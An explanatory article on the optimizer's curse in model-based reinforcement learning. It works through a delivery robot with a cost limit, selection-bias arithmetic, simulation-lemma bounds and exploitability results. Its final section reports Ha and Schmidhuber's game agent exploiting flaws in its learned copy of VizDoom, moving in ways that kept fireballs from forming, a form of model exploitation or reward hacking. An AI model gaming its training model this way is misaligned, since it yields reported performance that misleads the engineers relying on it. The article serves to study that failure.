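# The optimizer's curse when a policy is evaluated in the learned model it was trained against

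## What it means to score a policy in the model that trained it

In reinforcement learning, a program improves a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, over many trials. Where real trials are dangerous or expensive, engineers can fit a model to records of past behaviour, train the policy in that model, and then run the finished policy in the same model to estimate how much harm it would do in reality. This estimate tends to be too low. Training favours policies that score well in the model, and some of them score well because the model mispredicts their effects. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, decision analysts' term for the tendency of the option with the best estimate to turn out worse than estimated.

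### A delivery robot with a cost limit

An imaginary company uses robots to deliver parcels along city pavements. A robot's state at each moment consists of its position, its speed, and the people and vehicles its sensors detect. The policy gives a probability to each action available in that state, such as waiting behind an obstacle or dropping off the kerb to pass it. Quick deliveries earn a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. Each near-collision, meaning a pass within half a metre of a person or vehicle, adds one unit of cost.

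The company keeps the two counts apart. If it simply subtracted near-collisions from the reward, a policy could make up for them with speed. Instead it fixes a cost limit, the highest cost a policy may have and still count as safe, and looks for the quickest policy under that limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines the cost as a discounted sum, which looks like this when written out term by term:

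$$C(\pi, s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c(s_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2) + \cdots\right]$$

Here π is the policy, c(s_t) is the cost of the state the robot reaches at step t, and the expectation is an average over random trips that start in state s_0 and follow π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a near-collision a hundred steps into the trip counts about 0.37 as much as one at the start. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. Deliveries do end, and some work, such as *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds up the cost over a trip of fixed length without discounting. From here on, the robot's cost is also an undiscounted count, in near-collisions per thousand trips.

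So far the company needs no model, because it could run a new policy on the street and measure the results. But it already has logged data from, say, 50,000 trips that its robots made under an older, very cautious policy. The data include the state, action, next state, reward and cost at every step.

### From the logs to a reported cost

The engineers first fit a learned dynamics model to the logs. Given a state and an action, the model predicts what comes next, and the engineers can generate whole trips that no robot ever made by feeding its predictions back in as new starting points. They then train a new policy on generated trips, making it as fast as they can while keeping its predicted rate of near-collisions under the limit. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this planning stage as "treating the empirical model as if it were the true environment". After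 training, the engineers run the policy through a few thousand more generated trips, count the near-collisions, and report 8 per thousand against a limit of 9. That figure is the in-model estimate, and the model they used to train the policy and produce the estimate is the optimization model.

The last step is a standard method for policy evaluation. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes it as estimating state transitions and rewards from data, then simulating trajectories to value the policy. If the policy was written before the model was fitted, errors in the simulation may overstate or understate its value. The problem arises when the same model was also used to choose the policy.

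Many researchers evaluate a decision with the model that produced it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, optimize a decision with it and report a gain. Of the 55 papers in their sample, 53 computed the gain with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the decision. Most of the papers deal with pricing or health care, not robots, but they follow the same steps.

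Safety is the plainest reason for it. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that learning from a fixed set of records avoids the risks of trial and error. Those risks are real on a pavement. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reported that a delivery robot in Estonia moved into traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people. Whatever caused that crash, few companies would want to test on the street whether a new policy risks another.

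The logs alone also contain little data on the situations where a new policy would act differently from the old one. If the cautious policy left the kerb on one trip in 500, then 50,000 trips include 100 with that manoeuvre, and if one in 50 of those led to a near-collision, the engineers have two cases to study. Actual collisions are rarer still. After one of its robots shattered a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, Coco Robotics said the crash was its first with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. If the company is right, its earlier logs contained no examples of such a crash.

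A learned model fills such gaps by applying regularities from states the logs cover well to states they barely cover. This makes the model useful, but it also introduces errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts, from a few lucky trips, that cars always stop for a robot in the road. Training will then produce a policy that uses the road whenever the pavement is slow, because in the model the road is quick and carries no penalty. This is called model exploitation. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) links it to generated trips that "drift out of support", meaning into states and actions the logs do not cover.

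Hand-built simulators have errors too. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores delivery robots on the economics of their trips, takes its event counts from the simulator Isaac Sim. According to its limitations section, those counts have been only partly validated against real deployment, and close rankings should be interpreted with caution. A difference between 8 and 9 near-collisions per thousand trips is an example of a close result.

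### Three options worth nothing

The bias can arise even when the model is good. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who introduced the term optimizer's curse in a 2006 article, illustrated it with three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each option's value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85 (passage reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). Since the option is worth zero, the average disappointment is also 0.85.

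Selection produces the gap. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the analyst reports the highest one, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if it is too high.

For costs, the bias has the opposite sign. When a decision minimizes an estimated cost, that estimate is on average below the true cost, as *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains. Suppose the robot company, like the analyst, has three candidates to choose from. Each policy has a true cost of 10 near-collisions per thousand trips, and the limit is 9, so all three are unsafe. The company's estimates are again independent and right on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of them then averages 10 − 0.85 × 2 = 8.3, which is under the limit. The estimate for a single policy chosen beforehand would fall under the limit about 31% of the time, but the lowest of the three estimates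 does so about 67% of the time.

Policies compared in the same learned model share many of its errors, so the figure of 0.85 does not apply to them. But the bias cannot reverse direction as long as each estimate is right on average before anyone chooses a policy.

The idea goes back to bidding for oil leases. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining bought virtually everything it had bid on at a sale in the Gulf of Mexico, then found it had overbid. Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, who worked on the company's bidding strategy, published their analysis in 1971. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, credits their article with the first use of the term "winner's curse". *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their hypothesis that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize", even when the estimates for all the tracts are correct on average. Harrison and March brought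 the idea into decision analysis in 1984, calling it postdecision surprise. Smith and Winkler's version needs no rival bidders, only one decision maker with several estimates. Work on learned policies uses both "winner's curse" and "optimizer's curse" for the effect.

### A good model, a good policy and a correct number

People often defend an in-model estimate by pointing to the model's accuracy. Engineers measure that accuracy by hiding some logged trips, having the model predict them, and averaging the error over the situations in those trips. If the model is wrong only about what happens in the road, and the road makes up 0.1% of the logged steps, the model will still score very well. But a policy that spends a tenth of its time in the road encounters the error a hundred times as often as the old policy did. Even a model that is highly accurate on its training data leaves errors for the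 optimization to exploit, according to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025). Yet accuracy was the most common justification in the survey by Bastani and colleagues, offered in 25 of the 53 papers.

A policy can be good even when its estimated value is wrong. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) revised some figures from their original article and reported both how often the analyst picks the best option and how far the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average. With the options three units apart, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time and the average excess falls to 0.07. In these examples, the analyst does well to choose the option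 with the highest estimate but should not budget on that estimate.

If the company wanted only the safest available policy, it might tolerate a wrong cost estimate as long as the policies were ranked correctly. With a cost limit, the estimate itself matters because the company has to compare 8 with 9, and even a policy correctly identified as the safest may exceed the limit. The limit also creates another way for bias to affect which policy is chosen. Training looks for speed and admits any policy whose predicted cost is low enough, so a fast policy with a true cost of 12 is admitted if the model predicts a cost of 8.

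### Ways to check the number

A street trial would measure directly how the policy performs, but it would also run the risk the company set out to avoid. Without such a trial, researchers use four kinds of check, which differ in what they withhold from the optimizer.

Engineers often fit several models, called an ensemble, to the same logs, for instance by training one type of neural network from several random starting points. They can train the policy in some of these models and score it in another, called a held-out model. This removes the advantage that the policy gains from quirks of the models it trained in, but not the advantage it gains from errors that all the models share. A separate evaluation model serves the same purpose but comes from its own fitting process, possibly with different data or a different type of model.

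The company could split its data, choosing its policy with the trips from odd-numbered weeks and estimating the cost with the trips from even-numbered weeks. For that estimate, it could fit a separate evaluation model to the even-week trips, in which case the reported cost would still be a model's prediction, or it could work directly from the recorded outcomes. Only four of the 53 papers in the survey by Bastani and colleagues split their data.

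An estimate from recorded outcomes, with no prediction of unseen ones, is a model-free estimate. The usual technique is importance weighting, also known as inverse propensity weighting: the engineers count each logged trip more or less heavily, so that the old trips stand in for trips under the new policy. Say that at a blocked pavement the old policy waited 90% of the time and took the road 10% of the time, while the new policy would take the road half the time. A logged trip on which the robot took the road gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and one on which it waited gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average of the near-collisions on all these trips estimates the cost of the new policy. Where a trip involves several choices, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step, which *PERRY* (2025) writes as

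$$\rho(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

with π_e for the new policy, π_b for the old one and H for the number of steps in the trip τ.

If the engineers know the old policy's probabilities, this estimate is right on average, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states. It can still be far off in any single case. A trip on which the robot took the road at two blocked pavements gets a weight of 25, and a handful of such trips can determine the whole result. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a choice between a learned model, which has low variance but uncontrolled bias, and weighting, which has severe variance. It adds that engineers often have to estimate the old policy's probabilities, which brings some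 bias back. "Doubly robust" estimators combine the two methods and are accurate if either the model or the weights are.

Weighting also requires trips that were not used in training, because a policy can fit chance patterns in raw records as easily as the errors of a model. If the old policy never took the road, the denominator is zero and the logs contain no such trip to weight. Any estimate of what would happen on the road then has to come from a model or a trial.

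## Why choosing a policy by its estimated cost makes the estimate too low

Smith and Winkler's three worthless options show the bias for one set of numbers. The general argument requires only that each policy's estimate is right on average before anyone compares the policies, regardless of whether there are three options or the errors are normal. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed for decisions in general that, under this condition, the chosen option turns out worse on average than its estimate.

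### The inequality and its two gaps

Suppose the robot company has several candidate policies. Policy i has a true cost C_i, and the learned model gives it an estimate Ĉ_i. The estimate depends on the luck of the logs: if the robots had happened to make a different 50,000 trips, the engineers would have fitted a slightly different model and got a slightly different number. Assume that, averaged over all the logs the company might have collected, each policy's estimate equals its true cost. The company picks the policy with the lowest estimate; call it i*. Then

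$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \hat C_i\right] \;\le\; \min_i C_i \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[C_{i^*}\right]$$

The left half holds because the lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for any given policy j. The average of the lowest estimate is therefore no higher than the average of j's estimate, which is C_j. This is true for every j, including the policy with the lowest true cost. The right half holds because the chosen policy's true cost is never below the lowest true cost, whatever the logs contain.

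The company reports the lowest estimate, so the average error in its report is the distance between the two ends of the inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C_{i^*}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \hat C_i\right] = \underbrace{\left(\min_i C_i - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \hat C_i\right]\right)}_{\text{simulation optimization bias}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[C_{i^*}\right] - \min_i C_i\right)}_{\text{optimality gap}}$$

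The terms "simulation optimization bias" and "optimality gap" come from *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019), which uses returns instead of costs, so its signs are reversed. The simulation optimization bias is the amount by which the reported cost falls below the true cost of the best available policy. The optimality gap is the extra cost to the company of sometimes picking the wrong policy. Muratore and colleagues correctly conclude from the bias that training overestimates a policy's performance, but the full overestimate also includes the optimality gap.

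They illustrate the problem with a catapult that is about to fire a person straight up, on either Mars or Venus. The person does not know which planet it is and wants to set the spring to minimize the expected height. To get simple numbers, let the planets be equally likely, and let the height be the squared distance between the chosen setting and the harmless one, which is 0 on Mars and 1 on Venus. The best setting is then 0.5, with an expected height of 0.25. Now suppose the person's only data comes from one earlier visit, to Mars. The person would choose setting 0, which has a predicted height of 0 but a true expected height of 0.5. A single visit to Venus would instead lead to setting 1, with the same predicted and true expected heights. In both cases, the prediction is 0.25 below the best achievable expected height and the true expected height is 0.25 above it, so the prediction is too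 low by 0.5.

With two earlier visits, both were to the same planet half the time, and nothing improves. The other half of the time, the person finds the right setting and predicts its height correctly. On average, the prediction rises to 0.125 and the true height falls to 0.375, so both gaps halve.

In the robot version, each visit is a simulator with its own randomly drawn masses and friction. Muratore and colleagues prove that adding a simulator never increases the average simulation optimization bias. An average over n + 1 simulators equals the average of the n + 1 averages that leave one simulator out, and a single policy used for all of those cannot do better than a policy optimized separately for each. The proof defines the true cost as the average over all simulators of this kind. If none of them includes ice, drawing more will bring the estimate closer to the cost on pavements without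 ice.

The two gaps are easy to confuse. In their 2006 article, Smith and Winkler gave the excess for options worth −1, 0 and 1 as 0.22, which they later attributed to an error in their simulation. The corrected figure is 0.54. Working through the example shows that 0.22 is the simulation optimization bias alone, and the missing 0.32 is the optimality gap. In the robot company's units, with true costs of 8, 10 and 12 and errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate averages 7.55. The policy chosen by that estimate has an average true cost of 8.64, so the estimate is too low by 1.09 on average.

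### How the bias grows with the number of policies

Suppose again that every candidate policy actually causes 10 near-collisions per thousand trips, and that the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The limit is now 8 instead of 9, so none of the policies should pass.

| Policies compared | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate is below 8 |
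|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 16% |
| 3 | 8.31 | 40% |
| 10 | 6.92 | 82% |
| 100 | 4.98 | over 99.9% |

All the policies cost the same, so the company cannot choose badly. The optimality gap is therefore zero, and the simulation optimization bias accounts for the whole error. The bias grows only slowly with the number of independent candidates, so the first ten add more to it than the next ninety. Even so, a million candidates would bring the chosen policy's average estimate down to about 0.3.

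Training changes one policy in small steps, and neighbouring policies share nearly all their errors, so a million training steps are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent candidates. It is hard to say how many fewer. But a policy contains many separate choices, one for each state, and each can look better than it is because of its own error.

*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) gives an example of how such small choices add up. A planner can include or leave out each of 100 items. Fourteen are worth 1 and the other 86 are worth −1, but the planner sees only three noisy measurements of each item, each with a variance of 2, and includes every item whose measurements average above zero. Judged by those same measurements, the selection is worth 18.36 on average, but its true worth averages 2.97.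 Including only the good items would yield 14, so 4.36 of the error is simulation optimization bias and 11.03 is optimality gap. No single item has an outlandish measurement, but the planner includes about nine or ten bad items that happened to measure well and counts them as gains.

### Passing a limit is also a selection

The bias remains when the company looks for a quick policy whose estimated cost is under a limit, rather than the policy with the lowest estimated cost. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) describes a systematic overvaluation of uncertain prospects that are chosen because their estimates pass a threshold. Marks considers this curse more general than the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

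When the estimates are of cost, the threshold keeps only the low ones. The table shows what happens to policies with different true costs when the limit is 8 and the errors are the same as before.

| True cost | Chance of passing | Average estimate among those that pass | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | 5.42 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 50% | 6.40 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 16% | 6.95 | 3.05 |
| 12 | 2% | 7.25 | 4.75 |

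A worse policy needs more luck to pass, so if it passes, its estimate understates its cost by more. The estimates of policies that pass therefore contain little information about how the policies differ. For example, policies with true costs of 8 and 12 near-collisions have average estimates less than one near-collision apart.

These averages do not depend on the number of candidates. Suppose the engineers train one policy at a time and stop at the first that passes. If every policy truly costs 10, they will need about six attempts, and the policy that passes will have an average estimated cost of 6.95. The bias is about as large as if they had picked the lowest of ten estimates, even though they never compared two. Choosing the quickest of several passing policies also leaves the average at 6.95, provided speed is unrelated to the errors. For the robot, the two are related, because a model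 that wrongly treats the road as harmless makes quick policies look safe, which makes the selection worse.

The share of passing policies that are safe depends on how common safe policies were among the candidates. Suppose one candidate in ten has a true cost of 6 and the rest have a true cost of 10. A safe candidate is about five times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, but there are nine times as many unsafe candidates, so 63% of the policies that pass are over the limit.

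### What a second model reports

One remedy is to score the chosen policy in a second model. This helps less the more the second model's errors resemble the first's.

Write e_i for the first model's error on policy i and f_i for the second's. Let both have the same standard deviation, a mean of zero and a joint normal distribution, with correlation ρ, and let the errors on different policies be independent. The second error then splits into two parts, f_i = ρe_i + u_i, where u_i has a mean of zero and is independent of the first model's errors. The company chose its policy with the first model alone. That choice had no way of favouring a low u_i, so for the chosen policy u_i still averages zero. But the choice did favour a low e_i, and the second model inherits a share ρ of it:

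$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat C^{(2)}_{i^*}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[C_{i^*}\right] - \rho\, b, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[C_{i^*}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\hat C^{(1)}_{i^*}\right]$$

Here b is the first model's bias, which is 3.08 for ten policies that all cost 10. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model's estimate averages 10, which is correct. The average falls to 7.54 at ρ = 0.8 and to 6.92, the same as the first model's, at ρ = 1. With a limit of 8, the second model's average estimate for the unsafe policy is below the limit for any correlation above 0.65.

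If one model gives an estimate of 6.92 and another gives 7.54, the second figure is some evidence for the first but doesn't confirm it. A lower correlation would probably have produced a higher second figure. But shared errors can also produce close agreement, and two models fitted to the same logs are both affected by all the chance variation in those logs, however different their designs.

If the second model's errors have a different spread, ρ is multiplied by the ratio of the second standard deviation to the first. A noisier second model with the same correlation therefore gives a lower cost estimate. The formula also assumes that both models are right on average for each policy. If the sensors miss cyclists at dusk, near-collisions with those cyclists will be missing from any model trained on the sensor records, and both models' cost estimates will be too low for every policy that drives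 at dusk. Selection doesn't cause this error, so it remains even when ρ = 0.

### Ten actions with five tries each

Learned dynamics models are especially prone to this bias because a single prediction can rest on very little data. Suppose a robot at a blocked pavement has ten ways of getting past, and each leads to a near-collision one time in five. The old policy was cautious and tried each only five times. The chance that a given action led to no near-collisions in five tries is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The chance that this happened for at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or 0.98.

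If the engineers estimate each probability by counting, their model will therefore almost always contain an action that looks free of risk. Training selects this action because it meets the limit without reducing speed. On average, the lowest of the ten observed rates is 0.004, while the true rate is 0.2. The model is fitted properly, and the average of the ten observed rates is a good estimate of the true rate.

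With ten times as much data, almost certainly no action would have a clean record. But the lowest of the ten observed rates would still average about 0.12, so the company would understate the risk by 40%.

Instead of counting tries of each action separately, engineers who use neural networks have the network predict an action's outcome partly from the outcomes of similar actions. This reduces the effect of luck but introduces other errors, because a manoeuvre may be riskier than the ones it resembles. These errors mean that a policy's estimate is no longer right on average, so the inequality as stated no longer applies. The lowest estimate is still, on average, no higher than the lowest of the policies' average estimates. If some policies' estimates are systematically too low, training can select those policies as well as the ones whose estimates are low by luck.

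### How errors build up over a trip

Reinforcement learning has a standard result on how far a model's errors can take an estimate from the truth over a whole trip, called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With a cost in place of the reward it becomes

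$$\left|C(\pi) - \hat C(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this bound, ε_R is the largest error in the predicted cost of a single step, and γ is the discount factor. ε_T is the largest distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For example, if the model gives one state a probability that is 0.01 too low and another a probability that is 0.01 too high, the distance is 0.02. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears squared in the second term because a wrong next state can affect the cost of every step that follows.

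With γ = 0.99, no error in the step costs and 1% of the probability in the wrong place, the bound is 99. The highest possible cost is 100, so the lemma barely constrains the estimate.

Lobel and Parr traced this to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It counts another misplaced 1% at every step, and after enough steps the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead follow the overlap, meaning the share of probability that the model and reality still place on the same states. Each step preserves at least 99% of it, so after 100 steps at least 37% is left. This leads to a smaller bound:

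$$\left|C(\pi) - \hat C(\pi)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

For the same numbers, this bound is 49.75, about half the highest possible cost. Lobel and Parr also show that no smaller bound is possible by constructing a pair of two-state worlds that reach it exactly. In a version of their example adapted to the robot, the robot has stalled across a cycle path, where it adds one unit of cost at every step and never gets clear. The model gives it a 1% chance of getting clear at each step, so the predicted discounted cost is 50.25, while the true discounted cost is 100.

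In this example the error lowers the estimated cost, but it could as easily have raised it, since the lemma limits only the size of the error. Training selects policies for their low estimated cost, so it favours those whose cost the model underestimates, such as one that risks stalling on the cycle path.

The bound holds for every policy, including one that training picked because of the model's errors, and in that respect it is stronger than any accuracy test on logged trips. But ε_T has to cover the worst case over all states and policies, and the engineers cannot measure it for the situations that matter, which the logs barely contain.

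Lobel and Parr extend the argument to the optimality gap. If B is the largest error for any policy, the truly best policy can look worse than it is by up to B, and the policy chosen in the model can look better than it is by up to B. The chosen policy can therefore be worse than the best by at most 2B, which is 99.5 out of 100 in the example.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study the same question for systems whose states are positions and speeds, where a prediction can be slightly off. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their bound separates errors in predicted motion, ε_dyn, from errors in predicted reward, ε_rew:

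$$\left|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

J is the discounted return. L_f, L_r and L_π are Lipschitz constants for the system's dynamics, the reward and the policy. Each caps how much the output can change per unit change in the input.

The proof tracks the distance between the real trip and the predicted one. Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most L_f(1 + L_π) and adds a new model error of at most ε_dyn. If the new error is 1 centimetre per step and the factor is 0.9, the old errors fade and the two trips never get more than 10 centimetres apart. With a factor of 1.1, they can be 16 centimetres apart after ten steps and more than 11 metres apart after fifty. The bound requires the factor times γ to be below 1. Timor and colleagues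 leave open the case where it is 1 or more, which could well include a robot that has to react sharply to traffic.

The bound also does not apply to the robot company's count of near-collisions. The company counts a pass at 49 centimetres as one unit of cost and a pass at 51 centimetres as none, and a count that jumps like this has no finite Lipschitz constant. To use the bound, the company would have to replace the count with a cost that rises gradually as the robot gets closer.

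In 525 numerical tests, Timor and colleagues found no violation of their bound. The actual error was 1.5% of the bound in the median test, but more than 99% in a few. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of the error in any particular case, but it can hardly be tightened in general.

They also prove that generating more trips during training averages out zero-mean random noise in the predicted rewards, but not systematic error, which continues to push the policy in the wrong direction. Similarly, running a million generated trips instead of a few thousand in the final evaluation makes the estimate of the cost in the model more precise but does not improve the estimate of the cost on the street.

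### Reversed rankings are a different problem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) contains the most general result so far on what optimization does with a wrong model. Its definition of exploitation concerns the order in which two models rank policies. Write J_T(π) for the value of policy π when the world follows the transition model T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

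$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If T is reality and T′ is the learned model, an engineer who relies on the model will prefer the policy that is worse in reality.

The main theorem is that such a pair nearly always exists. It applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy along with every policy obtained by a sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The set of all policies is one example. On any such set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value.

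If a small change to a policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, then making the change and making its reverse give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no small change within the set has this effect, the models always agree on which changes are improvements, and the paper proves that they must then rank all the policies in the set the same way. Restricting the set does not help much, because the theorem also holds for policies within any fixed distance of the optimum and for policies that are nearly deterministic.

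A finite list of candidates, like the company's ten, may or may not contain a reversed pair. For reward functions, mild conditions are known to guarantee that some imperfect substitute preserves the ranking on a finite list. The 2026 paper found that the same conditions are not enough for transition models, and it does not identify which conditions would be.

Since the theorem has no minimum size for a reversal, it also counts trivial ones. The paper therefore adds a second definition, in which both differences must exceed a tolerance ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it then derives a safe horizon:

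$$H = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\right)$$

Here δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any one step. If 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, no reversal larger than ε is possible. The proof uses the bound B from Lobel and Parr. In a reversal larger than ε, the model and the real system rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible if neither error exceeds ε.

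With 1% of the probability misplaced and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. The robot's discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps, at which the model could misplace only about 0.01% of the probability. These are worst-case figures. In two exploitable examples with a horizon of 10 steps, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. The smaller reversal came from the less accurate model, so judging the two models by overall accuracy would have misidentified the more dangerous one.

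None of this shows that the company's cost estimate is too low. If two policies truly cost 10 and 11 and the model predicts 14 and 13, the ranking is reversed, but both costs are overestimated. If the model instead predicts 7 and 8, the ranking is correct, but the company reports 7 for a policy that costs 10 and breaks the limit of 8. When all the policies cost the same, as in the examples with ten candidates, there is no true ranking to reverse, but the lowest estimate is still far too low.

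Reversals cause the optimality gap, because the company picks a worse policy than it could have only when the model ranks that policy above a better one. The simulation optimization bias can arise without any reversal, and a company that has to meet a cost limit needs to worry about both the gap and the bias. The safe horizon protects against both when the model's only errors are in its transitions. Within that horizon, the model's error for every policy is at most ε, so the model can't understate any policy's cost by more than ε.

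### When the bias is absent or small

There is no selection bias if the company chose its policy before fitting the model, or chose it using data whose errors are independent of the model's. The bias is small if one policy is clearly the best. With three options whose true values are two standard deviations apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's corrected figures. If the robot company's true costs were 6, 10 and 14, for example, the estimated cost of the chosen policy would be too low by an average of 0.42.

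Errors that all the policies share do not affect which has the lowest estimate, so they create no selection bias. If the errors on any two policies have a correlation of r, the bias is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors. With r = 0.75 it halves, and the lowest of ten estimates averages 8.46 rather than 6.92. Selection bias is therefore less of a concern when the candidates are close variants of one another. But the reported estimate still includes the shared error, which may be large in any single case.

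More data reduces the bias to the extent that it makes the estimates more precise. When the errors come from random sampling, four times as many trips halve their standard deviation, which also halves the bias if the policies are equally good. In the example with 100 items, Gupta and colleagues found that the planner would still overstate the result by about 23% even with eight measurements of each item instead of three. Learned dynamics may improve more slowly than sampling theory suggests. In one synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the reward model's error by a factor of about nine, but the dynamics model's error by a factor of only 1.3.

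An analyst can also correct the estimates before choosing. Suppose the true costs of ten candidates vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the estimation errors also have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest raw estimate then averages 5.65, while the true cost of the policy with that estimate averages 7.82. Half of the variance in the estimates is error, so the analyst moves each estimate halfway to 10, which raises the average lowest estimate to 7.82. Each corrected estimate is the average true cost of policies with that raw estimate, so it is unbiased whichever policy the company picks. However, this correction requires knowing how much the true costs vary. If all ten policies actually cost 10, moving the estimates halfway gives an average lowest estimate of 8.46, which is still too low.

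Finally, engineers can make the model deliberately pessimistic. MOReL, a 2020 method discussed in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, sends generated trips into a state they cannot leave whenever they reach transitions about which the model is highly uncertain. If engineers give that state a high cost, the estimate for a policy that uses the road may end up above its true cost, and the company might turn down a safe policy. Training in such a model still favours the policies with the lowest estimates, and these will include those that make mistakes the uncertainty measure did not flag.

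## A game agent scored inside its own learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned copy of a video game and then tested it in the real game. They published both scores at five settings of the learned game, so their results show how far an in-model estimate can be from the real score, and in which direction. The scores are survival times, so an overoptimistic estimate is too high.

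### The real game and the learned one

The game is Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter Doom. Monsters at the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average over 100 consecutive games is above 750 steps.

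Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random moves and used them to build a system with three parts. The first is a network that compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 64 numbers. The second is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It takes the current 64 numbers and the player's move, and predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The third is the policy, called the controller, which has only 1,088 weights, one for each of the 64 numbers that describe the frame and one for each of the 1,024 numbers in the recurrent network's memory.

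Once the recurrent network could predict both the next frame and the player's death, it could replace the real game in training. An evolutionary algorithm then trained the controller. In each generation, it ran 64 controllers 16 times each in the learned game and used their average survival times to generate the next 64. Training used the real game only for the recordings.

### Fireballs that never formed

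In early experiments, the agent learned movements that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game.

Such a flaw was likely because the recordings were of random play, which seldom includes long, purposeful patterns of movement. The recurrent network therefore had little data on what should follow them. Its copy of the game was rough in other ways too, and even the number of monsters didn't stay constant.

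The controller also had unusually good access to the flaw. A person playing Doom sees only the screen, but the controller received the recurrent network's memory, which is the state of the learned game and determines whether a fireball will form. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. The controller had a weight on every number in that memory, and each of its moves fed into the next memory update. Evolution could therefore find weights that made the controller respond to the first signs of a fireball with whichever move would cancel it.

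A policy could also exploit the rule for dying in the learned game. The recurrent network predicts a probability of death at each step, and the game ends only if this probability exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than drawing deaths at random. But a policy that kept the predicted probability at 40% would never die in the learned game, while if the real risk were 40% per step, it would survive ten steps less than 1% of the time. They do not report that any agent exploited this rule.

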